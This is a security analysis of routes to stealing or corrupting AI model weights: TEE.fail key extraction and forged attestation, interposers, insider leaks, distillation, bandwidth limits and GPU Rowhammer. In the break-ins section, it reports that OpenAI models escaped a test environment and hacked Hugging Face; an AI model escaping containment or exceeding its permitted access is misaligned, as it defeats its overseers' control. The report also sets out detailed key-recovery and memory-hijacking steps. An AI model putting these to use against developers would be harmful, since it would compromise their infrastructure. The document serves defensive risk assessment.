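
For now, the largest models are too big for personal devices. A phone with 16 gigabytes of memory could hold only about 3% of a model like Mistral Large 4, even at 4 bits per weight. The closed models at risk on phones and laptops are much smaller.

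## Stealing keys and forging attestation instead of reading weights

A side channel could leak a 256-bit encryption key far sooner than a model's weights, because a 4-bit copy of a model with 1.05 trillion weights is about 16 billion times larger than the key. If the signal were a millionth as strong as the noise, Kraken's 2-megahertz radio would need at least about 46,000 years to receive the weights, but only about a minute and a half for the key.

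Both figures are theoretical minimums, and a key with even one wrong bit is useless. But the attacker can test a key by trying to decrypt a small piece of the file. If he has read all but 30 of the bits, he has about a billion combinations left, which a computer can try quickly.

This helps only if a key protects the weights and the attacker can reach hardware that handles that key. Both conditions depend on how the developer gets its weights onto the machines that run them.

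### How a machine earns the key

The machine has to decrypt the weights before an accelerator can use them, and confidential computing does this in a protected area that the operator can't read. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes confidential computing as a way to separate three roles: the cloud provider runs the chip, the manufacturer secures it, and the customer controls the data.

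On current servers, the protected part is usually a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the processor encrypts with keys that the host's software never receives. Intel's version is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. NVIDIA added a matching feature to its GPUs with the H100, but it works only alongside TDX or SEV-SNP.

Before handing over any secrets, the developer needs evidence that the machine is what it appears to be. Attestation supplies this evidence in the form of a signed statement from the hardware. A developer could use it to release weights as follows:

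1. The developer encrypts the weights, sends the file to the operator, and keeps the key in a separate key service.
2. The operator's server starts a confidential virtual machine. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software it loads, which would change if anyone altered the software.
3. The processor signs the fingerprint. A certificate from the manufacturer shows that the signature came from a genuine processor.
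4. The GPU signs its own report on its firmware and settings.
5. The key service checks both signatures and compares the reports with the values it expects. If everything matches, it sends the decryption key to the virtual machine over an encrypted channel.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights, encrypts them again for the trip to the GPU, and the GPU decrypts them in its own memory.

The GPU's signature traces back to a key that NVIDIA burns into each chip during manufacture (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, 2026). NVIDIA runs a service that supplies the expected firmware values for the comparison in step 5, according to *EnclaveX* (2026), which describes a system built on these features.

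Companies already use confidential computing to protect weights. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* gives the example of Deepgram and Fortanix, which use it to keep voice model weights encrypted while the models serve customers. RAND's SL4 protections also rely on it.

Under this procedure, a thief can try to steal either the key that decrypts the weights or the key that the processor uses to sign its attestation. With the signing key, he can forge an attestation that any computer is a genuine protected machine, and the developer's service may then send him the decryption key.

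### Three attacks on server memory

In 2025, researchers published three attacks that use a memory interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket. Lee, Jung and colleagues had already shown in 2020, in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, that someone tapping the memory connection could learn which addresses a protected program used, because the processor encrypted the data but not the addresses. Equipment like theirs reportedly cost around $170,000, while the 2025 attacks were much cheaper and obtained much more than addresses.

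WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, is a passive attack. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the researchers built the interposer from second-hand electronics for under $1,000 and used it to extract the attestation key of SGX, Intel's older form of confidential computing. The extraction took less than 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum.

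Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, interferes with memory traffic. Its interposer behaves normally while the server starts up, then redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls once he flips a switch (The Hacker News, 2025). KU Leuven says the attack costs under 50 euros, works on both Intel and AMD servers, and leaves no trace. Intel acknowledges that on SGX the attack allows reading and writing protected memory at will. If a model's weights were in that memory, the attacker could read them directly.

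However, WireTap and Battering RAM work only on DDR4, an older generation of memory. The servers that host current data-center GPUs generally use DDR5, which is faster and harder to tap. TEE.fail, which the Georgia Tech and Purdue group disclosed in October 2025, works on DDR5.

### How TEE.fail extracts a signing key

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built a DDR5 interposer for under $1,000 with tweezers, a simple soldering iron and an outdated logic analyzer, which records digital signals. They could read only encrypted data, but the attack works because the encryption is deterministic. As in HyperTheft, the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, and TEE.fail uses this to recover keys exactly.

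Intel's processors sign with ECDSA. For each signature, the program picks a new secret number k and multiplies a fixed point on a mathematical curve by k. To save time, it works through k a few bits at a time. If it takes four bits at once, for example, it first prepares a table with 16 entries, one for each possible group, and then looks up the entry for each group in k.

Careful programmers write this code so that every lookup takes the same time and touches the same addresses, which defeats an attacker who measures timing. But it doesn't stop the values from repeating. Chuang and colleagues build a dictionary of the table's encrypted entries. When the program fetches an entry, they match its ciphertext to the dictionary and learn four bits of k, so recovering a 256-bit k takes 64 matches.

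Anyone who knows k for one signature can calculate the private key d:

d = r⁻¹(sk − h) mod n

Here r and s are the two halves of the signature, h is a hash of the signed message, and n is a public constant. The attacker knows all of these, so a single signature is enough.

The same dictionary attack would not work on the weights. The processor encrypts memory in 128-bit blocks, each holding 32 4-bit weights, so a dictionary of every possible block would need 2¹²⁸ entries. The attack works on keys because the program that uses the key repeatedly uses values from a short list.

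An attacker with an interposer needs control of the operating system as well as a few minutes with the hardware. Intel requires at least eight memory modules for TDX, with two channels each, and the researchers could record only one channel. They therefore modified the operating system to place the data they wanted on the module they were tapping. They also forced the processor to fetch the data from memory instead of its cache, and paused the protected program at the right moments so the recording would line up. The server's owner already has both kinds of access, but a cleaner who slips an interposer into someone else's server has only physical access.

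Chuang and colleagues extracted several kinds of key:

- From Intel machines with fully up-to-date security status, they took the Provisioning Certification Key, which vouches for the keys that sign attestation reports. They could then sign any SGX or TDX report they liked.
- From a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors, they took signing keys used by OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. AMD had added a feature that hides ciphertext from the host's software, but an interposer reads it straight from the wires.
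- From the protected software of Secret Network, a blockchain, they took a private key that let them obtain the network's master key. For this they didn't need to forge any attestation.

The Secret Network theft is probably the closest match for stealing a model's decryption key directly. A key service would normally send that key over an encrypted channel, which the virtual machine needs a private key to set up. An attacker who extracted the private key, as the researchers did, could read the decryption key when the service sent it.

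### Borrowing a GPU's report

A forged Intel report covers only the main processor, but a service that releases model weights should also require a report from the GPU. Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer as their own, without breaking NVIDIA's signature.

This worked because nothing in the attestation report tied the GPU to a particular virtual machine. According to Intel's documentation, its attestation service collects separate evidence for the virtual machine and the GPU, and forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA for checking. Both sets of evidence can be valid even if the two pieces of hardware have never been connected. The researchers wrote on their website about the attack that they didn't even own a GPU, according to Goodin's 2025 Ars Technica article, *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*.

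The method was tested on dstack, a tool for running software inside TDX. Two applications that used dstack, one of them a chat interface for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation checks while running with no protection. A user of the chat interface would have believed the hardware was hiding the conversation from the operator, who could read all of it.

An attacker trying to steal model weights would use the same deception on the developer instead of the user. The developer's key service would receive a valid Intel signature, a valid NVIDIA signature and the expected software fingerprint, which the attacker can copy from a legitimate machine. It would then release the decryption key to an ordinary computer. The attacker can buy a compatible server, extract its signing key at home, and use that key to sign reports for any other computer, without attacking the developer's hardware.

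### What the chipmakers answered

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the attack affects its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6, and says such physical attacks remain out of scope. Intel had taken the same position on WireTap and Battering RAM, and did not plan to list them in the public vulnerability catalog. A spokesman told Goodin that full protection would involve significant cost trade-offs.

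AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation because SEV-SNP doesn't cover physical attacks. AMD told Goodin that SEV-SNP can help against someone who reads memory chips after the machine is off, but not against someone who taps them while it runs.

NVIDIA's position is less clear. In *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a white paper published two months before TEE.fail, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) exclude "sophisticated physical attacks" but promise protection against "basic physical attacks", among which they list interposers on DDR memory. But they leave that memory's encryption to the CPU makers, both of which exclude interposers. After TEE.fail, NVIDIA told Goodin that physical controls, together with protections such as TDX, reduce the risk to GPUs.

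The exclusions have some justification, since a large cloud provider guards its buildings well, but many customers buy confidential computing so that they don't have to trust whoever runs the building. Goodin found more than a dozen organizations whose descriptions of the technology were confusing, misleading or false on this point. Anthropic, a frontier developer, had written in a post about securing chats that the protected environment "includes protections against physical attacks".

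### Fixes since 2025

The underlying weakness is in the memory encryption, which Intel told Chuang and colleagues it can't change on existing processors with a software update. They therefore expect interposers to keep working for the foreseeable future. Early versions of SGX used stronger, randomized encryption, but only for a few hundred megabytes. Servers need to protect up to a terabyte, and randomized encryption at that scale would slow them down severely.

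Intel offers a stronger integrity mode on its newer Xeons, which can help against attacks that redirect addresses, such as Battering RAM. It isn't aimed at TEE.fail, which doesn't redirect addresses. A programmer can also pair every 64 bits of sensitive data with a 64-bit counter that starts at a random value, so that the ciphertext stops repeating. This doubles the memory the data takes up, which would be wasteful for a trillion weights but adds little for a few keys.

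The more practical fix is to check where a machine is. Ordinary attestation verifies what a machine is running but not whether it is in a guarded data center or somebody's basement. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects have begun adopting location checks or lists of approved processors since the disclosure. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) proposes using small timing differences between chips to tie a result to one GPU at one place on the network. That method is for ordinary tenants and consumer cards without special security hardware, so it doesn't replace the attestation a frontier developer would use.

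A list of approved processors is a strong defense for a developer that knows exactly which servers should run its model. A signing key from a second-hand server would identify the wrong machine, and the service would refuse it. The attacker would have to extract a key from one of the approved servers, which again means getting past guards and device searches. But the list can't protect against the people who run the approved servers, or against a government that orders them to cooperate.

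### What a thief would still need

The researchers obtained signing keys and blockchain secrets and showed that unprotected applications could pass attestation, but none of these experiments took a large model's weights. Going on to steal a model would take little further work for some attackers and a lot for others.

A customer who hosts a closed model on his own premises has the most to gain from these attacks. He already has the encrypted weights and controls the server and its operating system, so he lacks only the decryption key. Confidential computing is supposed to make this arrangement safe. If the developer's key service accepts any machine with valid signatures, TEE.fail comes close to defeating that protection with equipment that costs less than a single accelerator.

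An outsider is much worse off because, although he can forge attestation without going near the developer's data center, he doesn't have the encrypted file. For a model like Mistral Large 4, he would have to get at least 525 gigabytes from the developer's storage or network. He would also have to reach the key service, which a sensible developer wouldn't expose to the public internet. Someone who can do all this has already broken deep into the developer's systems and may not need an interposer.

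A cloud provider's technicians and managers fall in between. They may be able to copy the encrypted file, and some can open the servers, but they work under surveillance and around colleagues. Goodin reports that one of the researchers' devices fits in a 17-inch briefcase, and that the attacker doesn't need to reconnect it once he has the key. Such a device is far easier to hide than a probe that must stay in place for days.

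A developer that runs its model in its own data center without confidential computing has to trust its administrators not to copy the weights from memory, though there is no attestation for an attacker to forge. When attestation fails, a developer that relied on it has to trust the operator in the same way.

### Tapping the GPU itself

Instead of stealing keys, a thief might prefer to put an interposer on the GPU's memory, where the weights are decrypted. Gu and colleagues confirm that code and data must be readable there while the GPU works on them. Anyone who could record the memory traffic could copy the weights without statistical analysis.

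But the memory of a data-center GPU has no socket. The manufacturer stacks it inside the same package as the processor, under protective layers, and connects the two with dense wiring. An attacker would have to open the package and probe that wiring while the chip kept working. Gu and colleagues consider this technically challenging and likely to destroy the chip, and NVIDIA's protections don't cover it. A state could afford to ruin many GPUs while it practiced, but it would need a working tap on every chip that held part of the model, and none of the interposer attacks attempted anything similar.

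The connection between the main processor and the GPU is easier to reach. NVIDIA encrypts it differently for every message, so identical data never looks the same twice and TEE.fail's dictionary would not work. But the link is only as safe as its session keys, which the GPU and the driver in the virtual machine derive from a shared secret they agree on at startup. Gu and colleagues warn that a compromised virtual machine effectively undermines the GPU's protection too.

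This suggests another route to the weights, though nobody appears to have tried it. On many systems, the encrypted weights pass through a staging area in ordinary memory on their way to the GPU. The operator's software can read that area, so an operator could save a copy as the model loads. If they then used an interposer to extract the virtual machine's half of the key agreement, they could work out the session key and decrypt the copy. Chuang and colleagues took a comparable key from Secret Network's software, so the idea isn't far-fetched, but only an experiment could show whether it works on NVIDIA's driver, which may handle its secrets differently.

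The links between GPUs also matter, because a frontier model runs on several GPUs. In the H100 generation's eight-GPU mode, traffic between the GPUs is unencrypted, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur. During normal use, this traffic is mostly partial results, not weights, but it would help an attacker with a probe work out the inputs to each layer. The newer Blackwell generation encrypts it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes weights as protected on the processor, in GPU memory and on every link in between.

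Customers still have to trust the operator for part of that arrangement. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) examined Blackwell B300 systems in which several customers share the switches that connect the GPUs. A customer can check that the GPUs are in confidential mode and that the connections are healthy, but attestation doesn't yet cover the software that manages the switches or the routes it sets. Encryption should keep misrouted traffic unreadable, so this is a gap in what customers can verify more than a known way to steal weights.

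Outsiders can't easily judge how many other gaps there are, because NVIDIA publishes few details of its design and keeps most of the firmware closed. Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct much of the design from patents and intercepted messages. They studied a single H100 at a time and reported their security findings to NVIDIA. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey, reports that nobody has systematically studied how language models leak through side channels inside protected environments. It also cites Foreshadow, an earlier attack that recovered SGX keys through a flaw in how Intel's processors ran instructions ahead of time. Foreshadow worked entirely in software, so stealing a key doesn't always require physical access to the server.

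## Insiders, software exploits and other routes to the same weights

A thief who wants a frontier model has easier options than using a hardware side channel. Recruiting an employee, breaking into the developer's network or finding an unprotected copy can each provide the complete file. The thief can also open a customer account and train an imitation on the model's answers. A side channel makes sense only if these routes are unavailable or much riskier.

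### What leakers and thieves have taken

The two best-known leaks of model weights involved no hacking. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online for anyone to download. Meta had been giving the language model to researchers who applied for it. In January 2024, a compressed copy of a Mistral model appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. RAND bases its count of one, or arguably two, irreversible leaks of a leading model on these cases.

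In both cases the developer had already given the complete file to outsiders, and the leaker only had to upload it. So the leaks don't show that anyone can take weights from a developer that keeps them on its own servers. The Mistral leak does suggest that a compressed copy can be worth having, since one headline described the model as nearing GPT-4's performance.

The best-documented theft by an employee of a frontier developer was of designs and software. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). A later indictment put the number above 1,000. The files covered Google's TPUs, GPU systems, network cards and the software that coordinates thousands of chips in a supercomputer, but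 the list includes no model weights. Ding had founded a company in China that proposed to train large models, and prosecutors said its documents indicated plans to replicate Google's computing platform. The files could have helped the company train its own models but not run Google's.

In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August because, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. The theft convictions stood, and in September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison.

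In a more recent and still unproven case, American prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. A court filing says he also used an internal AI tool to look up which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers, and that a Saudi royal had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. The alleged target was conversation, so this isn't a theft of weights either. But the case resembles a hardware attack in that an insider allegedly left a hidden recorder running in a developer's building. A recorder is far easier to plant in a meeting room than inside a server, and OpenAI still found this one.

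### Employees with access to the weights

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed widely about side channels, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk that developers should work hard to reduce. RAND counts careless employees as part of this risk, along with disloyal ones. Someone who falls for a fake login page or leaves a password in a shared document can give an intruder the same access a spy would.

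Nevo offers a simple calculation in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris. Suppose 50 employees can read the weights, and the developer is 98% confident in each of them. The chance that none of them leaks the weights is:

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

If each of 50 employees had a 2% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak would be about 64%. With ten employees it would be about 18%. The 2% is only an illustration, and the calculation assumes that each person decides independently. Nevo doubts that any chief executive knows 50 people well enough to be even 98% sure of each of them, given that someone might bribe or blackmail them for a file worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

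Some of RAND's experts insisted that developers must cut the number of people with access to the low tens, while others thought that unnecessary or unworkable. RAND suggests that developers can avoid much of this conflict by letting employees use the weights without reading them. For example, a researcher could use software that runs inputs through the model and returns the results from its last layer, but never returns a weight. The software has to be very restrictive, because a researcher who can look up even one weight at a time can write a loop that looks up all of them.

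A spy recruiting an employee can hide whom he works for. RAND points out that he can also adapt his story to the employee's beliefs, so he might tell someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast that the plan will slow it down. Colleagues sometimes notice that something is wrong. In a US Defense Department report that RAND cites, people had seen worrying behavior before the arrest in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data.

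Developers have been slow to restrict internal access, at least to their designs. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told The Indian Express that anyone there with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects. Some employees had argued that foreign governments could get sensitive information relatively easily. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security, and a person familiar with the matter said that in August it had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work. These complaints concern technical information in general, so we can't tell from them how many people could copy the weights.

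### Break-ins, misconfigured storage and stray copies

An intruder who takes full control of a server that lacks confidential computing can copy the weights straight from its memory. Intruders usually enter the company's network through a software flaw or a stolen password, move from one machine to another until they reach one that can read the weights, and then send the file out.

An intruder may use a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed, at any of these stages. RAND puts the market price of one at $10,000 to $2.5 million, and cites an estimate that a typical zero-day stays undiscovered by outsiders for five years. A state could buy several of the most expensive ones for a small fraction of what a frontier model costs to train.

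Nevo considers machine-learning software much less secure than most other software. Developers are rushing products to market, the tools depend on enormous amounts of other people's code, and usually nobody outside the chipmakers audits GPU firmware. RAND describes attackers exploiting flaws in Ray, a tool that many leading AI companies use to run their models. The flaws let the attackers compromise models, reach sensitive data and steal computing power to mine cryptocurrency.

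Attackers can also go through a supplier, without entering a building. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, a group that Western experts link to Russian intelligence corrupted a software update that 18,000 organizations installed. The group then targeted more than 200 of them, including Microsoft and several US government departments. Nevo says the intruders had about 14 months of undetected access.

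A thief may not need to break in if a developer exposes the weights by accident. In 2023, AI researchers at Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, including passwords, keys and backups of employees' computers, by sharing a link with overly broad permissions. RAND doesn't list frontier weights among the exposed data, but 38 terabytes could hold about 72 copies of a model like Mistral Large 4 at 4 bits per weight. RAND also warns about copies that the security team has forgotten or never knew about, such as training checkpoints or a researcher's temporary duplicate. A thief could steal the weights from a single unprotected copy, even if the developer guards the others well.

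AI is making break-ins faster. In July 2026, three OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* reports that the models took hours, while people familiar with the incident said a talented hacker would typically need a couple of weeks. OpenAI was running the models without their usual safety guardrails, so an ordinary customer couldn't easily have done the same. The attack was also conspicuous, with tens of thousands of automated actions that Hugging Face detected. We can't work out how quickly the cost of intrusion is falling from one comparison by unnamed sources, but skilled labor is a large part of that cost.

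Automated software attacks make side channels less attractive by comparison. A program can search for software flaws continuously and attack many companies at once, but a side-channel attack still requires someone to carry a probe into the building and attach it.

### Distillation through a customer account

Training an imitation of a model on its answers is usually called distillation. RAND counts it among the ways to steal a model, even though the weights never leave the developer's servers and the thief doesn't have to break into a building or hack a system.

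At Mistral's price of $2.10 per million output tokens, 10 billion tokens of answers would cost $21,000. Even if a closed model cost ten times as much, a company could easily afford it. The thief also has to pay for training and avoid detection. RAND recommends that developers look for unusual numbers of queries, from single users and across all users, because a careful thief will spread his queries over many accounts.

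OpenAI and Anthropic have both accused Chinese developers of distilling their models. The accusations rest largely on the companies' own usage records, which outsiders can't check. It's also hard to tell from the resulting model how much of its ability came from the copied answers and how much from its developer's own work.

A flaw reported in October 2026 could have made distillation cheaper. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes how researchers at the security firm Xint moved reasoning traces, the working a model writes out before it answers, from one OpenAI model to another. The flaw was in compaction, the process that condenses a long session so the model can continue it. Reasoning traces are valuable to an imitator because a model can learn from whole chains of steps instead of only the final answers. Xint showed that the method was possible,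 but its finding is not evidence that a rival used it.

Queries can also reveal some of the weights. RAND cites researchers who extracted the embedding matrices of several OpenAI models through ordinary paid access. Such an attack might help a side-channel attacker begin, because he needs a closed model's input embedding table to calculate the first layer's inputs. However, the method recovers the output table, which is the same as the input table only in some models, and it recovers that table only up to an unknown transformation. RAND's experts disagreed about whether queries could ever reveal the rest of the weights, with opinions ranging from very easy to obviously infeasible.

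### Limits on outgoing data

A developer can make model weights very slow to steal by limiting how much data can leave the servers that hold them. In one of RAND's examples, researchers can upload any code to such a server, but it can send out only 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, sending out a 525-gigabyte, 4-bit copy of Mistral Large 4 would take about 150 years.

RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher a quota of 1 gigabyte a month and capping the number of accounts at perhaps 50. It recommends a safety margin of at least tenfold for any limit, because a thief might compress the weights or need only some of them. The table shows how long each arrangement would delay a thief, with and without that margin.

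| Limit | Time to send 525 GB | Time to send a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| No limit, on a 1-gigabit connection | 70 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 50 accounts, 1 GB a month each | 10.5 months | 1 month |
| One account, 1 GB a month | 44 years | 4.4 years |
| 400 KB an hour in total | 150 years | 15 years |

The quota protects well against one dishonest researcher but poorly against an intruder who controls all 50 accounts. RAND advises keeping the total across all accounts below 1% of the model's size per year. For a 525-gigabyte model, that would leave each of the 50 researchers about 9 megabytes a month.

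A public chat service can't operate under such a tight limit. At about four bytes per token, 400 kilobytes an hour is 28 tokens a second, which might be enough for one customer. The developer can restrict the servers to sending text replies, but an intruder who controls a server could disguise the weights as replies to his own accounts. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry about 17 bits, so at 100 tokens a second, one account would need about 80 years to receive the whole model, and a thousand accounts about a month. The replies would look like gibberish, though, and RAND recommends monitoring for large amounts of unreadable output.

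RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some considered them extremely useful and thought they would barely affect legitimate work, while others expected them to be both ineffective and very disruptive. In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had begun limiting the bandwidth out of the systems that hold its weights. The announcement gave no figure for the limit, so outsiders can't calculate how long a thief would need to copy the weights out.

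Limits on outgoing data do little to protect designs and code. Ding's files ran to thousands of pages, but text and diagrams take up so little space that an employee could send them out unnoticed among ordinary traffic.

### Recordings that bypass the network

The strongest argument for side channels is that they avoid limits on network bandwidth. An attacker who records a chip's emissions can take the recording away without using the developer's network, so those limits don't slow the theft and no log shows that anyone opened the weights file.

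RAND's 400 kilobytes an hour is about 900 bits per second. A probe covering 3 gigahertz could in theory pick up almost 5,000 times as much information per second if the signal were a thousandth as strong as the noise. But a distant antenna with a very weak signal might get only about 3 bits per second, which is slower than the network.

An attacker with a side-channel recording still has to solve all the problems of recovering the weights from it, while an intruder who gets even a slow connection receives correct weights from the start. The recording itself may leave no log, but making it can leave other traces. Opening a server takes it offline, guards record who entered, and if the attacker sends prompts so that he knows some of the inputs, the developer has a record of them.

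Someone could also bypass the network by copying the weights to a storage drive. A drive that holds 525 gigabytes fits in a pocket, and someone who can smuggle a recorder into and out of a server room could probably do the same with a drive. If the developer lets people connect drives to machines that can read the weights, copying the file is far easier than measuring the chips.

A thief who can only get an encrypted copy of the weights, for instance from a backup or a discarded disk, also needs the key, and a side channel might provide it. Bandwidth limits would not stop the key from getting out, because even at 400 kilobytes an hour, a 256-bit key could be sent in less than a third of a second. The limits still protect the encrypted file, which is as large as the original, if every copy stays behind them. A developer that keeps encrypted backups in ordinary cloud storage loses this protection,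 so key theft is a much more serious danger to it than the direct recording of weights.

### When other routes close

Side channels seem likely to become more important as developers block easier attacks. RAND warns that extra protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weak protection against another, and a determined state will look for the weakness. A developer that spent its whole security budget on software and let anyone walk up to its servers would invite hardware attacks.

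However, if a probe can't recover a trillion weights today, blocking the easier routes won't change that. Side channels would account for a larger share of the remaining risk, but the total risk would be smaller. Many measures against insiders, such as admitting fewer people and banning personal devices near the servers, also make it harder to place a probe, but bandwidth limits and restricted software interfaces don't stop someone from measuring the hardware.

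The easier routes are also far from closed. Break-ins are getting faster, and a developer can't stop distillation completely while it sells access to its model. If a closed model's weights are too hard to steal, a state can build on an open model instead, which limits the value of a difficult hardware attack.

If developers close most of the other routes, attackers will probably try to steal keys and passwords long before they try to read weights from a chip. Researchers have already extracted keys from server hardware with cheap equipment. Someone who can touch the machines but has no login, such as a technician at a cloud provider, has the most reason to try this, because every easier way to the weights requires access he doesn't have.

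The table compares the main routes. Its entries on detection are rough judgements because thefts that nobody noticed don't appear in any public record.

| Route | Access needed | Completeness of the copy | Chance of detection | Public precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying by an employee or authorized recipient | Permission to read the weights | Complete | Low without monitoring, high under strict limits | LLaMA and Mistral leaks; Ding took designs and software |
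| Software break-in | A network connection and a flaw or stolen password | Complete | Low to moderate for a skilled state, higher if outgoing data is limited | Many thefts of other data, but no publicly known theft of a frontier model's weights |
| Misconfigured storage or a stray copy | A link or a weak password | Complete if the file is | Low | Microsoft's 38-terabyte exposure, with no frontier weights reported |
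| Distillation | Customer accounts | An imitation | Moderate, because the developer sees the queries | Accusations by OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Stealing a key through hardware | A few minutes with the server, control of its operating system, and the encrypted file | Complete | High in a guarded building, very low on the thief's own premises | Researchers have extracted keys, but no known model theft |
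| Near-field probe | An opened server that keeps running for days | A tiny part so far | High in a guarded building | Laboratory attacks on small GPUs |
| Far-field antenna | A position about a metre from the chip in tests | Almost nothing so far | Moderate inside a data center, low outside | One weight of three in a laboratory test |

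## Hardware attacks that corrupt a model rather than copy it

A saboteur may need to change only one bit of a model, whereas a thief needs most of its weights. Since 2025, researchers have ruined models on NVIDIA GPUs by using Rowhammer to flip bits in memory. In 2026, they used these flips to read whatever was in a GPU's memory, including a language model's weights.

### How one bit can ruin a model

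Many models store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number. One bit gives the sign s, five bits give an exponent e, and ten bits give a fraction m between 0 and 1,023. Together they represent the value:

w = (−1)^s × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + m/1024)

Take the weight 0.03125, which is 2⁻⁵. Its exponent field holds 10, or 01010 in binary. The leftmost of those five bits is worth 16, so if it flips from 0 to 1, the field holds 26 and the weight becomes 2¹¹, or 2,048. Other flips do much less:

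| Bit that flips | Sign, exponent and fraction afterwards | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 01010 0000000000 | 0.03125 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0 01010 0000000001 | 0.03128 |
| Seventh fraction bit from the right | 0 01010 0001000000 | 0.0332 |
| Sign bit | 1 01010 0000000000 | −0.03125 |
| Highest exponent bit | 0 11010 0000000000 | 2,048 |

A neuron adds up hundreds or thousands of mostly small products, so a weight corrupted to 2,048 dominates the sum, and the error spreads through later layers. The highest exponent bit is 0 in every weight between −2 and 2, which covers nearly all the weights in a typical network, so the attacker has a huge choice of targets.

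Bit flips probably do less damage to compressed weights. In one common 4-bit format, each weight is an integer from −8 to 7, multiplied by a scaling factor shared by a block of weights. Flipping one bit changes the integer by at most 8. But if the scaling factor is a 16-bit floating-point number, one flip can multiply every weight in the block by 65,536. Scaling factors take up a small part of the memory, so a random flip is unlikely to hit one.

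### GPUHammer and the first flips on a GPU

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) attacked an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 graphics memory. The memory's defense tracks up to 16 heavily accessed rows in each bank, or section, and refreshes their neighbors before any bits flip. The researchers overwhelmed this defense by accessing at least 17 rows in turn, and found eight bit flips in the four banks they searched.

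They then attacked five image classifiers running on the same GPU as the attacker. The attacker and the victim took turns using the GPU, and a popular memory manager reused freed memory immediately. The attacker could therefore free memory containing a bit he knew how to flip, and the victim's weights would be stored there. The table shows each model's accuracy before the attack and after one bit flip in a 16-bit weight.

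| Model | Before | After a flip in the highest exponent bit | After a flip in the lowest fraction bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% | 56.66% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% | 72.22% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% | 80.24% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% | 77.20% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% | 69.88% |

These models choose among 1,000 categories, so guessing would score about 0.1%. The figures are the worst of 50 attempts per model, each on a different weight, but eight attempts were enough on average to cut a model's accuracy by more than 99%. The same attack on 32-bit weights did little damage because none of the flips hit the highest exponent bit.

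*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same laboratory, reports that NVIDIA's main advice is to turn on error-correcting memory (ECC). On these GPUs, ECC adds one check byte to every 16 bytes of data. It can correct one flipped bit in that group and detect two, but it can fail to detect three. GPUHammer's flips were isolated, so ECC would have corrected them.

However, ECC takes up about 6% of the memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% in GPUHammer's tests. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found two cloud providers that leave ECC off by default on such GPUs. The provider used for GPUThor didn't let customers turn it on.

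### From flipping bits to reading memory

GPUBreach turns Rowhammer into a way to steal data. A GPU gives each program its own set of addresses and uses page tables to translate them into physical locations. A program can't read another program's data because its own page tables have no entries that point there. But the page tables are in the same memory as everything else, so Rowhammer can flip bits in them. The attack has four steps:

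1. The attacker finds a bit he can flip and gets the GPU's driver to put one of his own page tables there.
2. He flips the bit, which makes an entry point somewhere else, and tries again until it points to another piece of his own memory.
3. He frees that piece and gets the driver to put a second page table in it.
4. He can now edit the second page table as if it were ordinary data, and add entries that point anywhere in the GPU's memory.

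After that, the attacker can read and write other programs' memory directly, instead of inferring it a few bits at a time as *DeepSteal* did.

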